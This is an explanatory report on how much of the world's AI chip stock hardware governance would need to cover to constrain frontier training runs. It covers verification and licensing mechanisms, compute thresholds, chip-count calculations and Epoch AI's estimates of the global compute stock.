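# How much AI compute hardware governance must cover to constrain frontier training

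## What it means for hardware governance to cover compute

Hardware governance of artificial intelligence tries to limit or observe the training of powerful AI models by controlling the chips used for it. "Compute" means computing power. Chips attract regulators because they are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and power, whereas anyone can easily copy data or an algorithm. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also notes that a few firms dominate the supply, among them TSMC in fabrication and Nvidia in design. It cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. A rule covering only those chips would not affect phones, cars or laptops.

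An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training repeatedly adjusts those numbers to improve the model's outputs. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, a count of arithmetic operations, and the speed of a chip in FLOP/s, operations per second. Executive Order 14110, in force in the United States from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report any model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Eight billion people each doing one operation per second would take about 400 million years to do that many.

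An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI models require, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. One accelerator is far too slow to train a leading model, so developers link thousands of them into a cluster whose chips exchange results throughout the run. Frontier developers, those at or near the leading edge of AI capability, typically use more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to O'Gara and colleagues. In this report, a frontier cluster is any set of linked chips large enough to train a model near that edge within months.

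Chips differ in speed, so analysts count in H100-equivalents. The research institute Epoch AI converts by peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic, so a chip with twice the H100's peak counts as two. Real training runs never reach the peak because chips wait for data and for one another. The fraction of peak speed they reach is called utilisation. The work a cluster completes is therefore the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each, the utilisation, and the number of seconds the cluster runs.

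### The kinds of control

Location verification establishes roughly where a chip is. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip returns a reply signed with its own cryptographic key, and the server times the round trip. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS is less suitable because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to pass through data-centre walls. The timing method doesn't reveal the chip's exact address, the data on it, or what it is computing.

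Licensing goes further, since it can stop a chip from working. Circuitry on the chip allows normal operation only while the chip holds a valid, cryptographically signed licence, which a regulator or the manufacturer renews periodically. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty mechanisms and describes two such designs. In one, from researchers at RAND, a chip with an expired licence falls back to 1% of its performance. In the other, by the engineer James Petrie, thousands of small security blocks are spread across the chip, and each disables a piece of essential logic when its allowance of computation runs out. Ten thousand such blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100.

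Limits on linking chips rely on training's need for fast communication between chips. Each chip would keep its full computing speed but have fast connections only to chips in a fixed, pre-approved group, or pod. One proposal that Ansari reviews, which grew out of a request for comment by the US Commerce Department, would limit traffic in and out of the pod to less than one gigabyte per second. This would hardly affect the owner of a single small pod. But such limits could become less effective as training methods come to need less communication. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of what bandwidth limit would block frontier training and still permit legitimate scientific computing.

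The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes in detail. It adds a second chip, the guarantee processor, which checks the accelerator's work against a set of rules, and it encloses both chips in a casing that reveals or responds to tampering. A developer could then prove, for instance, that a run across many accelerators stayed below an agreed number of operations, without disclosing how the model works. The rules could change later if enough of the parties named in advance approved. A casing that only reveals tampering is enough to verify what a developer has already done, but to make a promise about future use binding, the casing would have to disable the accelerator permanently before an intruder got through.

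Data centres can be monitored from outside the chip without new hardware. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, power draw and network traffic to bill their customers, and inspectors can visit a building and count the hardware inside. Ansari cites software that used such records to distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. That result comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested such software on customers who try to disguise their work. Cloud records also omit chips that companies run on their own premises, where the only outside evidence comes from inspections and electricity use.

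### What exists in late 2026

Some shipped chips can already prove their identity through attestation, a signed statement about a chip and the state of its software. Intel, which runs a service that verifies these statements, lists Nvidia's H100 and newer B200 as supporting attestation for single chips and for several together. Location verification can build on attestation, and Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100s.

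Estimates of the cost of location verification vary. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, puts a software-only scheme at under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Ansari notes that this assumes several dozen servers. Transformer attributes to IAPS an estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. All of these sums are small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars a frontier developer spends, so cost is probably not the main obstacle. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes timed signals backed by physical inspections as the most feasible approach, but warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

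The nearest thing to deployment is Fleet Intelligence, a program that customers install on their servers to report the condition of their chips to Nvidia. Nvidia first presented it as an optional service, but said on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud firms that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use it as a check on smuggling. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the program monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is about as many as one frontier cluster contains, out of millions worldwide. According to Nvidia's technical account, the program is read-only, and its integrity check works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on Hopper, the generation of the H100.

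A chip counts as governed here if its location or use is verified or limited, either by a mechanism its owner cannot easily disable or by monitoring of the site that holds it. Owners who installed Fleet Intelligence by choice can presumably remove it, so most of the current 100,000 chips do not meet this definition. The neoclouds' chips might meet it once the requirement takes effect, but according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what penalty a firm would face for ignoring it.

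Commercial chips keep no trustworthy record of what they have computed. H100s contain performance counters, but Monfared, Ganji and colleagues report in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that whoever controls the host computer can reset or forge them, and they find no sealed log on the chip. Nor does Nvidia sell chips that need a governance licence to keep running. In August 2025 the company said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require only a way to locate exported chips. Bill Foster, one of its sponsors in the House, plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced processors to verify a licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo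 en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

The remaining controls are designs, with some partial prototypes. Ansari rates licensing and FlexHEG as needing research and development, and calls built-in limits on linking chips speculative. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding FlexHEG to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new generation would take a further 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older chips from frontier work. A manufacturer that began at the end of 2026 would reach that point between 2030 and 2034. Changing the low-level code on chips (firmware) or fitting components to existing servers could be done sooner, but would be less secure. Older chips displaced from frontier work would still run without the mechanism, and their owners could keep using them.

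### Which chips each aim requires

Coverage is the share of a given stock of AI compute that consists of governed chips. A coverage figure means little without a specified stock, and the right stock to use depends on the purpose of the controls.

Some proposals would cap training for everyone. Ansari describes one, the "Global Compute Pause Button" of Ramiah and colleagues, which would combine a chip register, licences and a hard limit on the operations a chip may perform. A universal cap must cover all chips that anyone could combine, including those sold before the mechanism existed and those made by manufacturers outside the agreement. Such a cap leads most naturally to a global-share target, which sets coverage as a percentage of the world's AI compute. Location checks do little to enforce such a cap, because a chip in its permitted location can still train a forbidden model.

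Overseeing only the known frontier developers involves far fewer chips. O'Gara and colleagues favour this focus because only a handful of organisations work at the frontier and their systems cause the most concern. They consider the many start-ups and academics who also use AI hardware less important to public safety. Governance would then have to cover only the clusters that those few organisations own or rent, and site monitoring could reach much of that hardware without redesigning any chips. This is targeted coverage, which is limited to chips that are in large clusters or that named developers or a particular state hold or could obtain. Its weakness is that it could miss a capable developer nobody has named.

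A government may instead want to deny large runs to a particular state, which is the purpose of US export controls on China. It must then count all the compute that the state and its firms could use: lawful imports, smuggled chips, chips made in the state's own factories, and time rented on machines abroad. A location check helps against smuggling. It does nothing about the state's own chips, whose makers have no reason to include it, and it cannot show who is using a correctly located machine from another country. Martin reports that the US Commerce Department addressed remote use with new rules in November 2026, which also require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. American developers' clusters on American soil are the target of domestic oversight, but they hardly matter for denial unless the rival state can rent or steal time on them.

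### The test, and why a percentage cannot meet it

For all of these aims, governance constrains a training run if no single actor can gather enough ungoverned compute to finish it in an acceptable time.

In that sentence, an "actor" may be a company or a state able to requisition the chips of every company on its territory. To "gather" compute is to buy, rent or seize it and link it well enough for one run. An "acceptable time" is however long the actor is willing to wait, and a longer wait reduces the number of chips needed. "Ungoverned compute" is the absolute amount of compute outside coverage, and what counts as ungoverned depends on the aim. For example, a chip with a verified location is governed if the aim is to stop smuggling, but effectively ungoverned if the aim is a universal cap on training, because the location check would neither prevent nor reveal a prohibited run.

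How much a given level of coverage constrains frontier training depends on who holds the ungoverned hardware. Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, 95% of them are governed, and a dangerous training run needs 100,000 for a few months. One million remain ungoverned. If a single state controls them all, it can carry out ten such runs at once, and governing the other 95% has achieved very little. If they belong to 10,000 laboratories and small firms with 100 each, 1,000 owners would have to pool their hardware for even one run.

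To be safe however the ungoverned chips are distributed, coverage must exceed 99.5% of the 20 million chips, which leaves fewer than the 100,000 needed for the run. This standard is severe only because it assumes that one actor could collect every ungoverned chip. If the best-placed actor could obtain only 80,000, the run would be out of reach at any level of global coverage, and governing millions more chips that this actor could never have obtained would make no difference.

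Covering a fixed percentage of the stock also constrains training less over time. If the world stock doubles to 40 million and coverage holds at 95%, the ungoverned stock doubles to two million. If better algorithms meanwhile halve the compute that the dangerous run needs, the ungoverned stock is enough for forty runs instead of ten.

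## From a dangerous training run to a number of chips

The figure of 100,000 chips in that example was an assumption. To estimate the number instead, anyone setting a coverage target must choose the size of training run to prevent, in FLOP, and work out how many chips could finish it in the time available. Lawmakers and the drafters of proposed treaties have put forward sizes from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The clusters needed for these runs range from a few hundred H100s to a few hundred thousand, so the choice of size largely determines whether governance must cover small server rooms or only the biggest data centres.

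### The thresholds and the reasons for them

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, legislators probably picked 10<sup>25</sup> to capture the leading models at the time of drafting. Those included OpenAI's GPT-4, trained with roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

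Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>. The law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains the higher figure as a way to target future, riskier systems rather than existing ones. No known model had passed that threshold when the article was written. President Trump revoked the order, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same number. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered a model only if its training compute also cost more than $100 million.

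The executive order set a much lower threshold, 10<sup>23</sup> operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Specialised models can be dangerous without being large. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took very little compute to train compared with a leading language model. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours.

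Proposals for international agreements go beyond reporting and would ban training runs above a certain size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, four of which name a cap. The "pause button" plan of Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would both ban runs above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and require a licence from 10<sup>25</sup> upwards. The strictest cap, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to developing superhuman AI. Its draft would also require approval and monitoring for any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.

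Nobody has shown that models become dangerous at any of these points. Regulators use the legal thresholds to decide which models to examine more closely, because they can easily estimate compute in advance but not capabilities. Erben and colleagues call the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk poorly understood. MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. They set their cap low because they think one that is too high would do enormous harm. They also expect better algorithms to make a 10<sup>24</sup> model more capable by the time any treaty took effect. Their cap is slightly below the training compute of several models that are already publicly available, including DeepSeek-R1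 at about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

### How large the biggest runs have been

xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run with a public estimate. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which is fifty times the European threshold, five times the American one and half the highest treaty cap. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model known to exceed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

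Estimates for other developers are much less certain, because most have stopped publishing the details of their training. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 but labels the figure "Speculative". It is based on guesses about how far Anthropic scaled up from earlier models, and the plausible range is 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the only evidence is a comment that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. From this Epoch infers between 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup>, a range nearly as wide as the gap between the EU and American thresholds.

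There appears to be no public estimate of the training compute for the closed models of 2026, whose developers release neither the weights nor an account of the training. Extrapolation is of limited help because individual developers have departed from the trend. Epoch AI finds that the compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and a year of such growth after Grok 4 would bring the largest run to about 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, above every proposed cap. But Epoch also estimates that OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although Epoch expected the next flagship model to be larger again. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to keep up the pattern of earlier GPT releases. The current frontier could therefore lie anywhere from about 5 ×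 10<sup>26</sup> to several times 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

### From operations to chips

Developers can calculate how much computation a training run will take before it begins. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to adjust the parameters. A run therefore takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A more detailed calculation that Erben and colleagues cite gives 4.06 × 10<sup>25</sup>, about 7% more.

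The same total also follows from the hardware: the chips, their peak speed, the utilisation and the time. For 23 models with enough published information to use both methods, the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Rearranging the hardware calculation gives the number of chips that a run requires:

**chips = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds)**

An H100 has a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second when it works with 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training, at least among developers who publish their methods. Utilisation in language-model training typically falls between 20% and 60%, and leading runs usually last two to four months. Taking 40% and 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, one H100 completes

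989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations.

Dividing each threshold by this figure gives the number of chips, from which power and cost follow.

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s for 90 days | Power for computing equipment | Cost to buy the chips | Cost to rent them for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 325 | 0.5 MW | $10 million | $1–2 million |
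| 10<sup>25</sup> | 3,250 | 5 MW | $100 million | $11–21 million |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 32,500 | 47 MW | $1 billion | $105–210 million |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 325,000 | 470 MW | $10 billion | $1.1–2.1 billion |

Real runs fit these figures reasonably well. Meta used 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, which would have taken 68 days at 40% utilisation. The Chinese developer DeepSeek made R1 from V3, a model it trained on 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower connections between chips. At the same utilisation, that cluster could complete R1's estimated total of 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 57 days. So a model close to the frontier in early 2025 needed a cluster about one-fiftieth the size of those the leading American companies were using.

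The power column uses 1,453 watts per H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives 1,275 watts for each chip's share of its server, plus about 14% for the other computing equipment in the building. The column excludes cooling and electrical losses, which would add between 10% and 70%. Even with these included, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP draws no more power than many ordinary commercial buildings.

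Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,000 each. The purchase column uses that price and excludes land, buildings and power supply. The rental column uses $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the range that Denain and Wu (2026) use in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Renting for a single run costs between a tenth and a fifth as much as buying, if a provider will lease that many linked chips at the ordinary price. An actor with $20 million could therefore rent enough chips for a run at the EU threshold but buy only a fifth of them. Controls on chip sales that don't cover cloud services would not restrict renting, the cheaper option.

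The biological threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP corresponds to only 33 H100s, or about four servers. Hardware governance can't realistically keep that much computing power from a determined laboratory or state. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* concedes that in some domains the compute required may be too low for a threshold to be practical.

*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* propose the same cap on total training operations, 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, but different limits on the speed of a computing system, 10<sup>19</sup> and 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s respectively. If those speed limits refer to peak 16-bit speed, they permit clusters of about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, the smaller cluster would need almost eight years to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and could complete only 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 90 days. For runs of ordinary length, the speed limit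 in *A Narrow Path* is therefore far stricter than its cap on total operations. The larger cluster could reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in a little over nine months.

### How much the number of chips can vary

The table's assumptions are moderate, and an actor could do considerably better or worse. Utilisation makes the most obvious difference. At 20%, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP needs 65,000 H100s instead of 32,500, and at 60% it needs about 21,700. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation for H800s because their connections and memory are slower. Restricting how fast chips communicate can therefore raise the number of chips a run needs, even if their peak speed doesn't change.

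Chips run faster when they work with shorter numbers. The H100's peak for 8-bit arithmetic is 1,979 trillion operations per second, twice its 16-bit peak, so a developer who trained in 8 bits at the same utilisation would need half as many chips. Only one of the models that Denain and Wu examined from the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai was trained in 8 bits, but DeepSeek used the format for V3. An 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one towards a FLOP threshold. According to Erben and colleagues, moving from 32-bit to 16-bit training makes little difference to a model's ability when the number of operations stays the same. If the same is true of moving to 8 bits, developers can train faster with almost no loss of capability.

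Newer chips reduce the count further. Epoch rates one GPU in Nvidia's GB200 system at 2.53 H100-equivalents, so about 12,800 of them could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, drawing roughly 27 megawatts compared with 47 for H100s. Amazon's Trainium2 is slower than the H100, so the same run would need about 50,000 of them. A coverage target that counts chips would go out of date with each new generation, which is a good reason to state the target in H100-equivalents.

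Hardware failures matter little. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, something breaks about every half-hour, but developers save their progress and restart from the last good copy. During the training of Llama 3, failures occurred every three hours and lowered utilisation by an estimated 1%. It matters far more when a run fails outright because the model turns out badly or the training becomes unstable. An actor who has to start again from the beginning needs twice as long, or twice as many chips to meet the same deadline.

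Reinforcement learning could raise the requirement by much more. In this stage of training, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. Most of the work is generating the attempts, which uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu put utilisation for reinforcement learning at 5% to 20% in the main text of their article but at 1% to 10% in the appendix on their simulation, so even specialists have no settled figure. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP might devote 20% of its operations to reinforcement learning, roughly the share that DeepSeek devoted to later-stage training for R1. If utilisation is 40% for the rest of the run, the run needs 52,000 H100s when utilisation during reinforcement learning is 10%, and 78,000 when it is 5%.

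These additional chips don't all have to be in one cluster. Copies of a model can generate attempts independently, and Erben and colleagues note that this work can run efficiently in smaller, scattered data centres. Reinforcement learning therefore increases the total number of chips an actor needs, but some of them can be at sites too small to train a frontier model alone.

It also makes a threshold harder to define. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, using about 54 trillion operations to choose each move and only 0.1 trillion to learn from it. A rule that counted only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues recommend counting any computation that produces training data specific to the model's current state, which would include self-play and the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. They would exclude the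 compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse, although the preamble to the EU Act counts synthetic data generation.

Leaving reinforcement learning aside, a 90-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP requires between about 10,800 H100-equivalents (8-bit arithmetic at 60% utilisation) and 87,000 (16-bit arithmetic at 15%). This eightfold spread is almost as large as the difference between one threshold and the next. Controls meant to deny a run to a capable opponent should assume a figure near the bottom of the range. The lowest figure itself is probably too low, because chips that calculate faster tend to spend more of their time waiting for data. The 90-day duration is only a convention, and an actor willing to wait longer would need fewer chips.

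### What a laboratory needs beyond the final run

All of these figures describe the final run, which produces the released model. Before that run, developers use large amounts of compute to test ideas at small and medium scale, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. Legal thresholds mostly exclude this work. Erben and colleagues recommend ignoring abandoned experiments because, they argue, these advance the field in general and contribute nothing directly to the finished model's parameters.

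Denain and Wu estimated how much this omits. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared that spending with the estimated cost of the final runs for the models each company released over a matching period, allowing one quarter between spending and release. Final runs made up 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. An earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6%, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion.

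These estimates are quite uncertain. A single video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and it could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%. The percentages are also shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP because experiments leave chips idle more often. Spending is still arguably the better guide for counting chips, because a laboratory must own or rent its idle chips too.

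A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes 32,500 H100s 90 days, or about 8,000 chip-years. If the developer's other research used as much compute relative to the training run as it did at these three companies, the whole programme would take between 35,000 and 83,000 chip-years. The developer would have to run at least that many H100s for a year, or half as many for two years. These figures are rough because each company's research supported several models.

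OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5, released that year, had a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5. A regulator tracking only final runs would have seen a decline. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and split its compute that year about evenly between research and running models for users. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 160,000 H100s for 90 days, less than a tenth of OpenAI's total.

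The right figure for a coverage target depends on the actor it is meant to stop. A laboratory trying to go beyond the frontier has to find out what works, so denying it chips for experiments could delay it even if it had enough for the final run. An imitator can skip much of that exploration. Denain and Wu argue that a competitor who learns from the leading companies could reproduce their results for a fraction of the original cost. Their data support this only weakly. MiniMax devoted a larger share to final runs than OpenAI did, as one would expect of a follower, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. A target meant to stop imitators should nevertheless assume that they need little more than the final run. Experiments are also mostly smaller than the run they prepare for, so a developer can spread them over several modest clusters and reserve the largest one for the final run.

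### Fixed thresholds and thresholds that move

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year as chips improve and budgets grow. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would have exceeded 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Across those dates, their uncertainty ranges ran from 25 to about 2,000. Epoch AI projects that about 30 models will have exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A regulator with a small staff can't examine that many closely.

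The EU is already dealing with this problem. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pressed for a higher threshold to spare their companies the extra duties, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. It made a review one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April it had not committed to a change, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months.

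Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, to capture only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also consider a threshold that would move automatically, for example by staying at one-tenth of the largest known run. Based on Grok 4, that would now be 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or about 16,000 H100s running for 90 days. If the largest run kept growing fivefold a year, the threshold a year later would correspond to 81,000 H100s running for the same period. Erben and colleagues caution that developers couldn't be sure which rules would apply to a model they were planning, and that leading laboratories could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose. They add that the formula wouldn't account for better algorithms that achieve the same capability with less compute.

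For hardware governance, that last drawback is the most serious. A reporting law can reasonably follow the frontier, because it is meant to give regulators an early look at the newest and least understood models. Under the one-tenth rule, a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would fall below the threshold after about five months of fivefold annual growth, and officials could turn to its successors. Controls meant to keep a dangerous capability out of reach can't relax like this, because the model would be just as dangerous. Their threshold has to fall as algorithms improve, even while the frontier rises.

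Erben and colleagues recognise that thresholds would have to fall over time to capture every model at a given level of capability. They advise against lowering them except as a last resort, because that would bring many old models under regulation, and they prefer to manage the spread of older capabilities by other means. This approach is sensible for an office with limited capacity to assess models. It is much less useful to someone enforcing a ban, who would have to identify those other means before leaving the threshold unchanged.

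Another proposal is to define thresholds in "effective compute", which adjusts each run's compute for progress in algorithms, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A cap might then be set at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP using 2023 algorithms, and it would allow fewer actual operations each year as algorithms improved. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute, since the size of the adjustment depends on which measure of performance the regulator chooses. Until there is an agreed method, a regulator who wants to keep the cap at the same level of capability will have to use judgement to lower the FLOP figure, and recalculate the number of chips each time.

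## Measuring how much of the world's AI compute is covered

Whether governance can constrain a dangerous training run depends on how the number of chips the run needs compares with the amount of compute outside governance. A regulator can estimate the ungoverned amount by counting the world's AI chips and subtracting the governed ones. Both counts are rough, because the world total comes mostly from sales figures and "governed" could mean only that a chip contains a security feature or that somebody actually checks it. Depending on the definition, governance in 2026 covered either more than half of the world's AI compute or almost none of it.

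### How Epoch AI counts the world's chips

Chip companies don't consistently publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* infers the numbers from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch takes the quarterly revenue from AI computing, splits it among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and divides each model's revenue by its estimated average price. For Google's TPUs, it starts from the AI revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the chips, and estimates the price from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. Amazon has disclosed some volumes for its Trainium2 chip. The figures for China's Huawei come from outside analysts.

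The results depend heavily on the assumed prices. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales data, Nvidia earned about $126 billion from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. That is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. At 2.53 H100-equivalents per Blackwell GPU, the Blackwell gap alone is more than a million H100-equivalents, or over ten clusters of 100,000.

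*Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch analysis from June 2026, puts the total AI compute sold through the end of 2025 at 20.2 million H100-equivalents. The first edition of the sales data, from January 2026, put it at "more than 15 million", according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Anyone who states coverage as a percentage should therefore give the edition and date of the total they used.

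Epoch AI estimated that total computing capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022, but growth has since slowed. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. These rates are for new sales, but if sales keep growing at a constant rate, the accumulated stock eventually grows at the same rate, because recent sales come to make up most of it. The November edition of Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year.

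If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year after the end of 2025, it would reach about 41 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026 and 53 million by the end of December. At the older rate of 3.3-fold a year, the December figure would be 67 million. The calculations below use an extrapolated figure of 50 million for late 2026. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, starting from 10 million and assuming growth of 2.25 times a year. Epoch's total would reach that level around September 2027 if it kept growing 2.6-fold a year.

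### What the total leaves out

Epoch tracks the main data-centre accelerators. It excludes Nvidia's chips for self-driving cars and its gaming GPUs, which some people use for AI. Data-centre products have brought in more than 80% of Nvidia's revenue since 2024, but that doesn't translate directly into a share of computing power, because gaming cards and data-centre chips sell at very different prices. A regulator worried about clusters of consumer GPUs would need a separate count.

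Older accelerators matter less. Epoch's records begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other companies. When the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, the last two years of sales make up 85% of everything ever sold, so chips from before 2022 can add very little. Epoch also doesn't subtract chips that have failed or been scrapped. This inflates the total, but probably only slightly, because most of the chips are new.

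The delay between sale and use has a larger effect. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers for others. In its work on chip users, Epoch AI assumes that it takes half a quarter to two quarters before the chips are in use. At the current growth rate, that means 11% to 38% of the computing power sold to date isn't running yet. With a lag of one quarter, the working stock in late 2026 would be about 39 million H100-equivalents instead of 50 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that the total also excludes chips that Nvidia and other sellers have made but not sold.

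Conversion by 8-bit speed introduces a different kind of error. Epoch usually gets similar ratios with other number formats, because halving the length of the numbers generally doubles a chip's speed. But some chips have no 8-bit mode, so Epoch compares their 16-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed. A chip that matched the H100 at 16 bits but had no 8-bit mode would count as half an H100-equivalent, even though it could do the same 16-bit training just as quickly. Coverage figures based on this conversion therefore give too little weight to ungoverned chips of that kind.

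Most of Epoch's estimates have a 90% confidence interval whose upper end is about twice its lower end. Epoch is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon's Trainium. Bookkeeping errors can also distort the total. One in the ownership data, which Epoch corrected in April 2026, had inflated it by around a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*.

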